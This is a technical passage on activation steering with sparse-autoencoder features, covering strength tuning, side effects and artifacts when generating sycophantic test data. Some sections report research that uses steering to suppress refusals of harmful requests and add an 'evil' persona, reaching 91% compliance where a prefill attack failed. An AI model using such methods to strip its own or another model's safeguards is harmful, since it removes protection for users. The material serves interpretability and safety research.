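Weak steering can also change the text without producing the intended topic. Ronge and colleagues amplified a tennis feature while Llama completed "My favorite sport is". The completion was about baseball without steering, soccer with a coefficient of 1, and tennis with a coefficient of 2.

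Features in the same layer can need very different strengths. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest coefficient at which a feature raised a model's refusal rate by ten percentage points. At layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, that coefficient ranged from 2 to 10, and 12 of the 100 features did not produce the increase even at 20. At layer 36 of the 9-billion-parameter model, 46 of 100 features did not produce it.

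Features with many similar neighbours in the SAE tended to need less steering strength, with a rank correlation of up to −0.55. A team can calculate this similarity from the SAE alone, before running the model. Khan and colleagues suggest that amplifying such a feature also activates its neighbours. If so, amplifying it may introduce unwanted properties, but they did not measure side effects.

### The Eiffel Tower Llama

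*The Eiffel Tower Llama* searched a public set of SAEs for Eiffel Tower features and began with one in layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Its highest recorded natural activation was 4.77. Anthropic had used strengths of five to ten times the natural maximum, which here would be about 24 to 48. With this feature, strengths above 20 almost always produced gibberish.

The experimenters then tried a range of strengths on 50 prompts and scored the replies as in AxBench. At low strengths, the replies hardly differed from normal ones. The best strength was about half the typical length of an activation, or roughly twice the feature's natural maximum. The tower began to appear in replies at about that strength, but fluency and relevance also fell sharply there. At higher strengths, the tower disappeared and the replies became strings like "E E E E E".

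No single strength suited every prompt. When the experimenters asked "Who are you?", a coefficient of 8 made the model describe itself as a large metal structure, while 11 produced gibberish. When they asked for business ideas, 8 had no obvious effect, while 11 made the model clearly mention the tower.

The experimenters tested the best strength on 400 other prompts and compared the steered model with one instructed to mention the tower in every reply. The steered model averaged 0.44 out of 2 overall and the prompted model 1.67. A reply that gets at least 1 for the concept, relevance and fluency has an overall score of at least 1, so a mean of 0.44 implies that more than half the steered replies got a zero on at least one of the three and would have to be discarded from a test set.

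Clamping the feature instead of adding a fixed amount made the tower appear more often without hurting fluency, although AxBench had found clamping less effective on Gemma models. A lower sampling temperature and a penalty for repeating tokens made the text more fluent. Both also leave traces in the text, so a team that uses them should generate the unsteered half of its benchmark with the same settings. Steering up to eight features at once improved results only marginally further.

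The half-length rule comes from one feature in one small model, so it is better used to centre a search over steering strengths than to replace that search.

### What a default strength can cost

Some tools choose both the features and the strength. Auto Steer, from the interpretability company Goodfire, takes a request such as "be funny" and generates examples that do and do not fit it. It then finds SAE features that separate the two groups and calculates a steering strength for each feature.

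*Mind the Performance Gap* (Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues, 2026) tested Auto Steer with 14 such requests on two Llama models. The models had to reason through 171 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. A judge model rated each answer on its coherence and on how well it showed the requested behaviour.

| Model and method | Behaviour (1–5) | Coherence (1–5) | MMLU accuracy |
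|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, no request | 2.8 | 4.6 | 64.1% |
| 8B, prompted | 3.0 | 4.6 | 66.2% |
| 8B, Auto Steer | 3.3 | 2.2 | 46.3% |
| 70B, no request | 3.1 | 4.9 | 85.5% |
| 70B, prompted | 3.1 | 4.9 | 86.9% |
| 70B, Auto Steer | 3.6 | 3.9 | 73.4% |

Auto Steer produced more of the requested behaviour than prompting did, but it greatly reduced accuracy and coherence, especially in the smaller model. The losses were largest for styles that the models did not already use when answering exam questions. Steering the smaller model towards humour reduced its accuracy to 32% and its coherence to 1.4.

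For a generator, the loss of coherence matters more than the exam results. Some of the lost accuracy comes from replies that gave no answer in the required format and were marked wrong. The behaviour ratings clustered at 1 and 5, so steering usually either worked fully or did nothing, and the average rating describes few of the replies.

Sprejer and colleagues tested only the recommended strength and note that a lower one might have done less damage. Their results are a good reason not to trust a default setting, but they do not show how well Auto Steer would work after tuning.

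### A procedure for choosing both

Suppose the team from the earlier sections wants 500 sycophantic replies. It should first set aside a few hundred tuning questions that resemble the benchmark questions but will not appear in the benchmark. The tuning replies should be as long as the final ones, because the effects of steering build up over a reply.

The team can then collect candidates, such as one or two contrastive vectors and SAE features whose labels or activating examples look relevant. Amplifying each at about a third to half of the typical activation length on ten questions will show which ones have a useful effect. The output score can help with this screening when the target is a topic, but someone should read the replies when it is sycophancy.

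The next step is to test a range of steering strengths. *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (2026), which steers prose between calm and stormy, tests eight relative strengths from 0.05 to 0.5 at each of 28 layers, or 224 settings. Steering was most effective in the middle layers at moderate to high strengths, but coherence fell as strength rose. A team with five candidate features could test each at eight strengths on 50 questions, producing 2,000 replies.

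A judge should score presence (whether the reply shows the property) separately from coherence, since a single average can hide a failure in either. A crude measure of presence can distort the choice of strength. The keyword classifier used by Khan and colleagues caught only 57.5% of refusals, so the minimum strengths they report are probably too high. A judge that detects only blatant sycophancy would likewise lead a team to choose a strength that produces exaggerated replies.

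Simple rules can remove the worst text before a judge scores it. Khan and colleagues removed replies of fewer than five tokens, replies that repeated a token more than 15 times in a row, and replies to which the unsteered model assigned extremely low probability. About 24% of replies at layer 20 failed these checks. A team should count such replies as failures when comparing steering strengths. If 80 of 100 replies are gibberish and 18 of the other 20 are sycophantic, the success rate is 18%. Leaving out the gibberish would inflate it to 90%.

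One way to combine the two scores is to set a minimum coherence score and, among the strengths that meet it, choose the one that produces the most of the property. Morise (2026) did this in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, steering Llama 3.1 8B to ask seven kinds of question with a minimum of 4.5 out of 5 for fluency and format. Questions about causes and about evidence lost quality at lower strengths than the other kinds, so each property needs its own sweep.

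Heyman and Vandeputte instead fix a target for average coherence and use binary search to find the coefficient that meets it. This makes it easy to compare candidates at equal coherence, but the search only works if coherence falls steadily as strength rises.

For test data, the team could look for the weakest setting that meets its targets, such as 70% of replies sycophantic and 95% coherent, because stronger steering tends to produce less natural examples. If the team is building training data for a detector, it may also want to score how varied the replies are.

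Two controls show whether the effect depends on the chosen direction. The unsteered model gives the normal rate of sycophancy, and a random vector of the same length, added at the same layer, shows the effect of any disturbance of that size. If 30% of replies are sycophantic without steering, 40% with a random vector and 75% with the chosen direction, then 35 of the 45 added percentage points depend on the direction.

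*Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) compares each sycophancy vector with ten random ones at the same strength. It also flags settings where the rate of sycophantic answers falls to about 50%, a sign that steering has broken the model and it is guessing at random. Without that check, a drop from 63% to 50% would look like an increase in honesty.

Fifty questions are enough to reject bad settings but not to separate similar ones. If a setting's true success rate is 60%, its measured rate has a standard error of about 7 percentage points on 50 questions and about 3.5 on 200. The team should therefore retest its best two or three settings on the remaining tuning questions before choosing one.

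The team should then fix the vector, layer, strength, sampling settings and rules for discarding replies before generating the test set. *Playing Devil's Advocate* runs the tuning five times with different random seeds, then fixes the coefficient chosen most often for testing. The team should not use the tested system's scores to make these choices. Adjusting the strength after seeing how many replies a detector catches can make the detector look better or worse than it is.

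## What else changes when a feature is amplified

The team now has a vector and a strength that usually produce coherent, sycophantic replies. Those replies may also be longer, more formal or more opinionated than unsteered replies, and a tested system could react to these differences instead of the sycophancy. The intended change is the on-target effect, and any other change is an off-target effect. Off-target effects are common even in fluent text, and many of the largest are changes in how much the model elaborates.

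### Social-bias features in Claude 3 Sonnet

A few months after Golden Gate Claude, Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) tested how predictably steering the same model's features changes its answers. The researchers chose 29 features, mostly about social bias and politics, and steered with each at strengths from −20 to 20. They measured accuracy on MMLU and on PubMedQA, a set of questions about biomedical research. They measured bias with BBQ, a multiple-choice test of whether a model relies on stereotypes, and with opinion questions about abortion and immigration.

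For all 29 features, accuracy stayed fairly stable at steering factors between −5 and 5 (the "sweet spot") and fell sharply outside that range. But steering within the range still had off-target effects, which checking accuracy alone would have missed. Raising a "gender bias awareness" feature from −5 to 5 increased the gender bias score by 10% and the age bias score by 13%. Raising an anti-abortion feature increased anti-abortion answers by 50%, as expected, but also increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%. Raising a feature about immigrants taking jobs increased anti-immigration answers by only 3.9%.

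Steering may not be the only cause of such links. The *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"* (Durmus et al., 2024) reports prompting Claude to hold various views on abortion and then asking it about immigration. Claude chose anti-immigration answers 16% of the time when told to generally support abortion rights and 51% of the time when told to generally oppose abortion. It may have learned that the two opinions often go together. If so, a simulated user who holds both could be realistic, and the off-target effect would matter only in a test that needs to separate the two opinions.

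The appendix also shows replies to a request to complete "I asked the nurse a question, and". The unsteered model offered six completions, some with "she" and one with "he". With the gender feature at 5, it gave one completion, with "she", and briefly explained why people often use that pronoun for nurses. At 12, it ignored the sentence and talked about women in elementary teaching. Even at 5, a tested system could tell the steered reply from the unsteered one by its format.

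The study covered 29 of the model's millions of features. The results were noisy because the researchers drew only ten answers per question. They also steered the model while it read the question, which may have changed how it understood what was asked. Steering only during the reply might have fewer side effects.

### Unwanted findings in X-ray reports

Off-target effects are easier to count when a text consists of separate factual findings. In *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders*, Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues (2025) steered MAIRA-2, a model that drafts chest X-ray reports. They trained an SAE on one of its middle layers, picked features with reliable labels and added each at a strength of 10 while the model wrote reports on 7,906 studies.

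A judge model compared each steered report with the unsteered report on the same X-ray. It gave one score from 0 to 1 for on-target changes, which were related to the feature's label, and another for off-target changes, which were all other significant changes. The researchers counted any score above 0.1 as a change, so a report could have either kind, both or neither.

Off-target changes were more common than on-target ones. Even for the best feature, only 11.3% of reports changed only in the intended way. Across all features, about 35% of reports did not change. For several features, more than half the reports had off-target changes and almost none had on-target ones.

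Amplifying a feature labelled "Describing findings without comparison to prior images" removed the comparisons with an earlier scan from one report and left the medical findings unchanged, so the judge scored it 1.0 on-target and 0.0 off-target. Another feature was supposed to be about notifying someone of findings by telephone. Amplifying it added a collapsed lung and a second build-up of fluid to a report, but no telephone call, and the judge scored it 0.1 on-target and 0.7 off-target.

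Some off-target changes have a medical explanation. For example, amplifying a feature for fluid around the lungs also made a report mention a partly collapsed lung, and the two conditions often occur together. Others partly reflect how Bouzid and colleagues measured change. If the original report said only that nothing had changed and the steered one described the lungs in detail, the judge counted a large off-target change. The 35% with no change also includes reports that already mentioned the concept, where steering had little to add.

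All features were amplified at the same strength, so some might have done better with tuning. Scoring the two kinds of change separately is still worth copying, because with a single quality score, readers could not tell whether a report had lost its comparisons or added a collapsed lung as a finding.

### How one behaviour affects 66 others

In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured off-target effects on a much larger scale. They listed 67 behaviours, such as asking clarifying questions, using analogies and showing empathy, and built a contrastive vector for each from about 50 pairs of prompts. They tested the 4- and 12-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3 and the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5.

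A side effect can only show up where the behaviour could occur, and a model is unlikely to show empathy while fixing code. Ong and colleagues therefore used 96 prompts of six kinds, including coding problems, angry customers and creative writing. For each vector, they found the widest range of strengths that kept the text fluent. They generated four replies to each prompt at each of five strengths in that range. A judge model scored every reply on all 67 behaviours, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4.

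For each prompt, they fitted a straight line to the scores. If s is the score for behaviour j in a reply generated at strength α, the slope is

slope = Σ(α − ᾱ)s / Σ(α − ᾱ)²

where ᾱ is the average strength. Averaging the slopes over the 96 prompts gives one entry in a matrix, M_ij, which describes how steering behaviour i affects behaviour j. The total change is the slope multiplied by the width of the range. With a slope of 4 and strengths from −0.05 to 0.05, for example, the score changes by 0.4 points.

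These strengths are relative to the typical length of an activation, as with r in the previous section. The highest usable strength was between 0.008 and 0.1 for the Gemma models, depending on the behaviour, and between 0.3 and 0.8 for Qwen. The rule of thumb from the Eiffel Tower experiment, about half the activation length, would have been far too strong for Gemma 3.

The researchers analysed the side effects of the 47 to 52 vectors that reliably changed the behaviour they targeted. After correcting for multiple comparisons, they found a significant effect in 33% of pairs in the smaller Gemma model, 49% in the larger one and 50% in Qwen. On average, steering one behaviour changed 22 to 33 others.

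The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points. Random vectors changed scores by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the usual strength, although that check used few prompts. The effects therefore depend on the chosen direction. The table lists some of the strongest effects in the smaller Gemma model.

| Steered behaviour | Other behaviour | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining policies clearly | Offering unrequested suggestions | +1.09 |
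| Working towards a solution | Giving examples | +1.04 |
| Giving minimal answers | Giving examples | −0.92 |
| Making code more secure | Offering unrequested suggestions | +0.92 |
| Explaining policies clearly | Writing punchy advertising copy | −0.89 |

These scores depend heavily on the judge model. A second judge model from another family ranked replies in much the same order (correlation 0.93). But when one of the researchers rated examples of 15 important behaviours without seeing the judge's scores, agreement met the study's standard for only four. The evidence that side effects are common is therefore stronger than the evidence for any single entry in the matrix.

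### The shift from terse to elaborate

Most of the large effects in the table are changes in how much the model says. Across the whole matrix, a single axis from terse to elaborate explains about 64% of the variance in all three models. Vectors at the elaborate end increase suggestions, examples and step-by-step explanations, while vectors at the terse end make answers minimal and punchy.

The judge might have produced this pattern by giving any long reply high scores for all these behaviours. Ong and colleagues tested that in two ways. First, they looked at unsteered replies, where the strongest pattern in the judge's scores explained only 9 to 10% of the variance. Second, they estimated how the judge's scores rise with length in unsteered replies and subtracted that effect from the steered scores. The pattern in the steered scores remained after this correction.

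Length is still a useful warning sign, because the further a vector pushed replies along the axis, the more it changed their length, with a correlation of at least 0.93. But if a team trims its sycophantic replies to the same length as the honest ones, the sycophantic half may still contain more examples and suggestions. There are also side effects to look for besides elaboration, since about half the significant effects hardly changed when the researchers removed this axis from the matrix.

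### Why similar vectors can have different side effects

A common way to guess at side effects is to compare the directions of two steering vectors using cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. If the flattery and verbosity vectors have a high cosine similarity, one might expect steering toward flattery to make replies longer.

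The trouble is that cosine similarity is the same in both directions:

cos(vᵢ, vⱼ) = cos(vⱼ, vᵢ)

Side effects are often asymmetric. Steering the smaller Gemma model towards thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, but steering it to disclose uncertainty made it less thorough. Perhaps a thorough answer has room for caveats, while an answer focused on uncertainty covers less of the question. Among pairs where both effects were significant, 18 to 26% had opposite signs. Cosine similarity is the same in both directions, so it must predict the wrong sign for one of the two effects in each of these pairs.

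Overall, cosine similarity between vectors explained at most 19% of the variance in side effects, and the best of several refined versions explained 23%. A low cosine similarity between a sycophancy vector and a verbosity vector is therefore weak evidence that amplifying sycophancy will leave the length of replies unchanged.

### Predicting side effects from unsteered text

Ong and colleagues' forecasting method treats the steered behaviour and the affected behaviour differently. It starts with 1,288 to 2,039 ordinary replies from the model, scored by the judge. The researchers use these to train a probe for each behaviour that predicts its score from activations four or five layers after the steered layer. They also fit a matrix W that predicts the activations at that later layer from those at the steered layer.

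To forecast how vector vᵢ will affect behaviour j, they use W to estimate what the vector will become by the later layer. They then check how far the result points along the behaviour's probe rⱼ:

predicted effect = rⱼ · (W vᵢ)

A positive result means the behaviour should increase, and a negative result means it should decrease. Swapping the two behaviours changes both the vector and the probe, so the method can predict opposite effects.

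The researchers tested the method on behaviours whose side effects they had held back. For the 10% of effects it predicted to be largest, it got the direction right 68 to 78% of the time, compared with 50 to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. When an effect in this group really was among the largest, the predicted direction was right at least 90% of the time, but the group contained only about a fifth of the largest effects.

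Cosine similarity predicted direction almost as well, at 66 to 75%, and the difference was too small to be reliable. The new method was better at ranking a vector's side effects from the largest increase to the largest decrease. It also works for behaviours that have no usable steering vector.

Knowing which behaviours change easily, whatever the vector, predicts the size of a side effect better than either method. It identified the largest effects more accurately than the forecast did. Learning which behaviours these are requires steering many vectors, but a team that hasn't done this can still check elaboration first, since it is one of them.

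Forecasting saves little work for a team with only one or two vectors. Measuring one vector's side effects directly took 1,920 steered replies, and the forecast needs about as many unsteered replies. Forecasting becomes worthwhile when there are dozens of candidate vectors, because the same probes and W work for all of them.

### Screening SAE features

Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, addresses a different question. It predicts which SAE features will steer cleanly, without saying which behaviours the others will disturb. The study steered with 300 features in each of four models and measured two things:

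- Stability is how consistently a feature changes the scores of possible next tokens. Duan measures it as the average cosine similarity, ignoring sign, between the change in each context and the average change.
- Collateral is the number of features in a later layer that change by more than 0.05, divided by the size of the change in token scores.

Duan then tried to predict both from statistics that require no steering. These include how closely a feature's direction resembles those of its neighbours, which features are active alongside it, and how strongly its direction points towards particular output tokens. Duan trained a model on these statistics using features already steered, then used it to rank new ones. The table compares features the model predicted to be clean with those it predicted to be messy, on text the model had not seen. Higher stability and lower collateral are better.

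| Model | Stability, clean / messy | Collateral, clean / messy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.610 / 0.538 | 3.49 / 4.01 |
| Pythia 70M | 0.879 / 0.803 | 0.68 / 0.71 (not significant) |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.174 / 0.214 (not significant) | 0.433 / 0.450 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.220 / 0.212 (not significant) | 0.209 / 0.281 |

GPT-2 small was the only model in which the screening clearly reduced collateral effects and made steering more consistent. In Llama, by far the largest of the four models, it reduced collateral effects by about a quarter but did not improve consistency.

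The statistic that best predicted collateral also varied by model. In GPT-2 small, features with many similar neighbours tended to have more collateral (correlation 0.47). Khan and colleagues had found that such features need less steering strength, so features that look easy to steer may also disturb more of the model. In Llama, the best predictor was how strongly the feature's direction affected the output tokens. A team would therefore have to steer a few hundred features in its own model before it could screen the rest.

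Duan's study also measured only the immediate effect of changing the activation at one token, before the model wrote anything, while a generator steers at every token of a reply. A low collateral score is a reason to try a feature first, but it does not show that the finished text will be free of side effects.

### Reducing side effects

Yang and colleagues found a trade-off between steering strength and side effects. The simplest way to reduce side effects is to steer less, but that also weakens the target property.

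Another option is to choose a vector that causes fewer side effects at the same strength. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) points out that ordinary methods treat shifts in all directions as equally harmful, although some do more damage than others. It measures how far steering pushes a model in unrelated directions. In a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, accuracy on six benchmarks was lower when this unintended shift was larger, with correlations stronger than −0.9.

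*STR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) changes the part of the model that receives the steering. Each transformer layer contains an MLP, a block that processes the vector at each position separately. Supervised Transcoder Replacement (STR) swaps one MLP for a transcoder, a network that approximates the MLP's output using a few active features at a time, and leaves the rest of the model unchanged.

The researchers aim to train the transcoder so that steering strengthens the target behaviour and leaves a chosen protected behaviour as it was in the original model. With steering off, the whole model should behave like the original. They then freeze the transcoder and compute an ordinary steering vector from its features. The steering method does not need to account for the protected behaviour, because the transcoder has already learned to preserve it.

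The experiments steered models towards corrigibility while trying to preserve their refusal of harmful requests, which steering towards unrelated goals can weaken. The researchers tried three steering methods on each of three models. On test data from new sources, the side effect on refusal was smaller in all nine combinations, and clearly so in eight. Preference for the corrigible answer rose by 2 to 11 percentage points in four combinations and fell by less than 1.5 points in the other five.

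These results are strong, but they cover only one target and one kind of protected behaviour. A team generating sycophantic replies would probably want to protect length, tone and factual accuracy on other topics, which the study did not test. The team would also need training examples for each, and the method could still cause side effects that nobody thought to cover in those examples.

### How longer replies can look more sycophantic

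Suppose the team steers a model on 200 questions and asks a judge to rate each reply's sycophancy from 0 to 10. The results, invented for this example, look like a success:

| | Unsteered | Steered | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length | 100 words | 160 words | +60 words |
| Average sycophancy score | 3.0 | 4.5 | +1.5 |

The team then looks at the unsteered replies alone and finds that the score rises by 0.2 for every ten extra words. At that rate, 60 extra words would add 1.2 points without any steering towards sycophancy:

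1.5 (total difference) − 6 × 0.2 (expected from length) = 0.3

Only 0.3 points are left for the intended effect. The vector may mostly make the model talk more.

This correction is rough because longer unsteered replies might really be more sycophantic, in which case subtracting the effect of length also removes some of the real effect. Comparing steered and unsteered replies of similar length is a useful second check. If the difference shrinks to about 0.3 in that comparison too, the team should look for another vector.

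Judge models often favour longer text. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026), four judges compared summaries of 200 news articles. Without any control on length, the longer summary won about 74% of the time, although the winner was only 13 or 14 words longer on average. The researchers then had the models rewrite their summaries until their word counts were close to a fixed length. The average gap shrank to about one word, and the longer summary's share of wins fell to 57%.

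Those judges were rating overall quality, so the bias may be larger or smaller when judges rate sycophancy. The bias also depends on the judge. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports that three judge models preferred answers with added padding, while Claude slightly preferred answers without it. Switching judges could therefore change how well the same steering vector appears to work.

### Separating intended from unintended change

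Subtracting the effect of length deals with one side effect. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (Chang, Schnabel and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to handle several at once. It describes each text by measurements such as length, formality and reading difficulty, each scaled from 0 to 1. Each text is then a point in a space with one axis per measurement, and changing the text moves it to another point.

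Let z₀ be the original text, z* the goal and ẑ the text the model actually writes. The error is the gap between z* and ẑ, which has two parts. The part parallel to the requested movement shows whether the model went too far or not far enough. The part at right angles to it is the side effect:

miscalibration = (parallel part of the error) / (distance from z₀ to z*)

orthogonality = (right-angled part of the error) / (distance from z₀ to ẑ)

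Suppose the team measures sycophancy and length. An unsteered reply scores 0.2 for sycophancy and 0.3 for length. The team wants to raise sycophancy to 0.8 without changing length, but the steered reply scores 0.6 on both. Sycophancy rose by 0.4 instead of the requested 0.6, so miscalibration is 0.2 / 0.6 ≈ 0.33. Length rose by 0.3, so the total distance moved is √(0.4² + 0.3²) = 0.5, and orthogonality is 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6.

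If miscalibration is high and orthogonality is low, the team can adjust the steering strength. If orthogonality is high, increasing the strength will probably increase the side effect too, so a different vector is the better choice.

Chang and colleagues applied these measures to models that were prompted to rewrite texts, without activation steering. Larger models came closer to the requested amount of change but still had large side effects. The best Llama 3 model had a median orthogonality of 0.72. When asked to make a text harder to read, it also made the text more formal. Generating several versions and keeping the one closest to the goal reduced the median error, but by at most 0.03 for each doubling of the number of versions. A prompted comparison set can therefore also have side effects.

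The result depends on what the team measures and how it scales each axis. For a generator, length, formality and the number of examples and suggestions are sensible first measures. Vocabulary diversity is worth adding, since *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) found that it fell to half the normal level or less in some amplified settings.

Steered replies should differ from honest ones in the same ways that natural sycophantic replies do. If natural sycophantic replies tend to be 20 words longer than honest ones, a steered reply that is 20 words longer does not have a length artifact. Even a few dozen natural examples give a better target than assuming that only sycophancy should change.

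When a property is hard to score on a scale, the team can show a judge the steered and unsteered replies to the same question and ask which has more of it. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) does this for human values. The target effect is the share of pairs in which the steered reply emphasizes the intended value more. Spillover is the average share for all the other values, and a figure above 50% means that steering has tended to increase emphasis on those too.

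Large changes in opposite directions can cancel out in that average. If steered replies win 80% of comparisons on formality and 20% on humour, spillover is 50%, the same as if neither had changed. A team making test data should therefore look at each property separately.

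## How steered activations and steered text differ from natural ones

Even a steering vector with few side effects produces activations that no prompt can exactly reproduce. This matters most for tests that use recorded activations, but the text can also show signs of steering, such as when the model stops halfway through a reply to apologise for going off topic.

### Why no prompt matches a steered activation

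Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) proved in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that, almost surely, no prompt can put an unsteered model in the same state as a steered one. A function is surjective if it reaches every point in its target space. Here the function maps prompts to activations, and steered activations are among the points it does not reach.

A model has a finite vocabulary and context length, so the number of possible prompts is finite. These prompts produce a finite set of activations in a continuous space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Intuitively, adding a steering vector to one of these activations is extremely unlikely to produce exactly another activation in the set.

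To state this formally, let aₖ(s′) be the unsteered activation at token k of prompt s′, and ãᵢ(s) the steered activation at token i of prompt s, both at the same layer. For any two different prompts,

P(ãᵢ(s) = aₖ(s′)) = 0

The probability is over the model's random starting weights, and "almost surely" means that exceptions have probability zero.

The proof treats the squared distance between the two activations as a function of the weights. This function is real-analytic, meaning a power series describes it exactly around every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or, with probability 1, non-zero at randomly chosen weights. Mishra and colleagues therefore need only one set of weights that gives a non-zero distance, and they construct one. They then use an earlier proof about unsteered models to extend the result from random weights to trained ones.

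The proof covers random vectors and mean-difference vectors from contrastive examples. Even if a vector is designed to match another prompt's activation at one token, the activations almost surely differ at the next token.

### What the experiments found

The main experiments used three models with about 0.5 to 1 billion parameters and two kinds of steering. One suppressed refusals of harmful requests, and the other added an "evil" persona. For each, Mishra and colleagues took ten prompts and tried to find a prompt that would produce the activations.

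SipIt is an algorithm that recovers a prompt from its activations. It tries every token in the vocabulary at the first position, keeps the one whose activation matches, and moves on to the next position. It recovered the original prompts from natural activations, but with steered activations it failed at the first token for every model and prompt tested.

The researchers then took the closest token at each position instead of requiring a match. This usually recovered the original prompt, even when the steering was strong. In one example, the steered model suggested sabotage in response to a question about how to get ahead at work. The reconstructed prompt was the same question, and without steering the model answered it with ordinary advice about goals and skills.

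SipIt only searches prompts of the same length, so the researchers also tried adding up to 64 examples of harmful requests with steered answers. With 32 or 64 examples, the Llama model often stopped refusing, but its activations were further from the steered ones than with no examples. Prompting and steering can therefore produce similar behaviour through different internal states.

Steering can also produce behaviour that a prompt attack does not. Mishra and colleagues used 572 harmful requests to test a version of Llama 3 8B that had extra safety training. The model never complied when they forced its replies to begin with "Here", but it complied 91% of the time when they steered it, judging by the absence of common refusal phrases. Steered replies from such a model could be useful examples of harmful text, but they would not show that users can get the model to produce it.

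### Saved activations and saved text

The lack of an exact natural match is a weak reason to distrust steered activations, because even a difference in the ninth decimal place would count as a mismatch, and that would hardly affect a probe. The size of the difference matters more, and Mishra and colleagues do not establish how close a natural activation could come to a steered one.

When a team adds a steering vector v with coefficient α at one layer and holds the text fixed, each activation at that layer moves by exactly |α|‖v‖. The SipIt results suggest that this shift does not bring the activation close to one that some other ordinary prompt would produce.

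Running the saved text through an unsteered model removes this gap, because the new activations come from a real prompt, even if its wording is odd. The new activations still differ from the steered activations that produced the text. When Mishra and colleagues had a Llama model copy a steered reply word for word, the model's activations did not match the steered ones.

Steering can persist in a language model's key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for earlier tokens so that the model can reuse them when processing later ones, saving computation. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) steered a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model while it processed a fixed first exchange. They then turned off the steering, kept the cache and asked the model whether someone had injected a concept. The text was the same with and without steering, so only the cache could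 reveal the difference.

Steering raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3% when the prompt gave no background information, but from 0.8% to 39.9% when the prompt explained how a model might detect an injection. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect. Steering also changed the model's answers to some confusing factual questions, so a contaminated cache can also affect answers to questions that aren't about steering.

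A team that turns off steering partway through a conversation should clear the cache and process the text again. It should do the same if the generator and the tested system are the same model and its software reuses cached results.

### Straight lines and curved paths

Ordinary steering moves activations in a straight line, but models may arrange some concepts along curves. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) tested whether steering along the curve gives more natural results. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and averaged the activations for each correct answer. The seven averages formed a loop, with the days in order.

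To move the model from one answer to another, they replaced its activation with points along a path between the two averages. A straight path from h₀ to h₁ is

h(t) = (1 − t)h₀ + t h₁

where t runs from 0 to 1. This path cuts across the inside of the loop. The alternative, manifold steering, fits a smooth curve through all the averages and follows that instead.

The most likely answer moved through neighbouring days in order along the curve. Along the straight line, probability jumped between non-neighbouring days, an effect the researchers call "teleportation". Near the middle of some straight paths, unrelated tokens became more likely than any single answer.

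The researchers measured how far the output probabilities strayed from natural ones, using the Bhattacharyya distance. For two sets of probabilities p and q, this is

distance = −log Σ √(pᵢqᵢ)

which is 0 when they are identical. The table gives the distance from the nearest point on a curve fitted to the model's natural outputs, accumulated along each path.

| Task | Straight path | Curved path |
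|---|---|---|
| Days of the week | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 |

On average, the curved paths stayed 2.8 times closer to natural outputs than the straight ones did. Wurgaft and colleagues also started with a natural sequence of outputs and searched for activations that would produce it. The paths they found resembled the curve more than the straight line.

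These results suggest a problem with using steering to produce a property at several strengths. If a model represents sycophancy along a curve, steering at medium strength may produce odd replies instead of moderately sycophantic ones, so a team should check that the replies become more sycophantic at each step.

Manifold steering is not yet a practical replacement for a sycophancy vector. Wurgaft and colleagues tested simple concepts and looked only at the next token, not whole replies. They also knew the order of the days and months before fitting the curves. For sycophancy, a team might first need examples graded from mild to extreme, and those examples might not lie on a single curve.

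### Repetition and fixation

Strong steering often produces repetition, which simple rules can catch. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) also reports that replies are often garbled, off-topic or hallucinated when steering is strong or applied at a late layer.

Fixation is harder to filter because the text can be fluent. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.3 70B how to calculate probability while amplifying a feature for body positions. The model began explaining probability in terms of "standing", "sitting" and "lying".

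This kind of fixation on a topic is easy to see. With a trait such as sycophancy, fixation might appear as praise in every sentence, whereas a real assistant would compliment the user once and then answer the question.

### Replies that correct themselves

The reply about probability then broke off with "Wait, I made a mistake!" and started again. A judge model gave the first attempt 0 out of 100 and the second 75. The second attempt explained probability but also mentioned Snell's law, which describes how light bends.

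McKenzie and colleagues looked for such restarts in five models, using 38 how-to questions and steering with features unrelated to the questions. They adjusted the steering strength for each feature so that first attempts scored about 30 out of 100 on average. They counted a restart only if the response contained an explicit statement that the model was starting over or correcting itself.

When steered, Llama 3.3 70B restarted its answer in 7.4% of replies, and in 3.8% of all replies the last attempt was better than the first. The other four models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, restarted in at most 1.2% of replies. Without steering, there were no restarts in 7,892 trials. Vectors made from Wikipedia articles led to successful restarts in 3.6% of replies, about as often as SAE features did, so changing the source of the vector may not reduce restarts.

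These restarts are an obvious artifact. At a rate of 7.4%, a set of 500 steered replies would contain about 37 replies with restarts, and a detector could identify all of them from phrases like "let me try again". Restarts also make labels ambiguous, since a reply might flatter the user and then take the flattery back.

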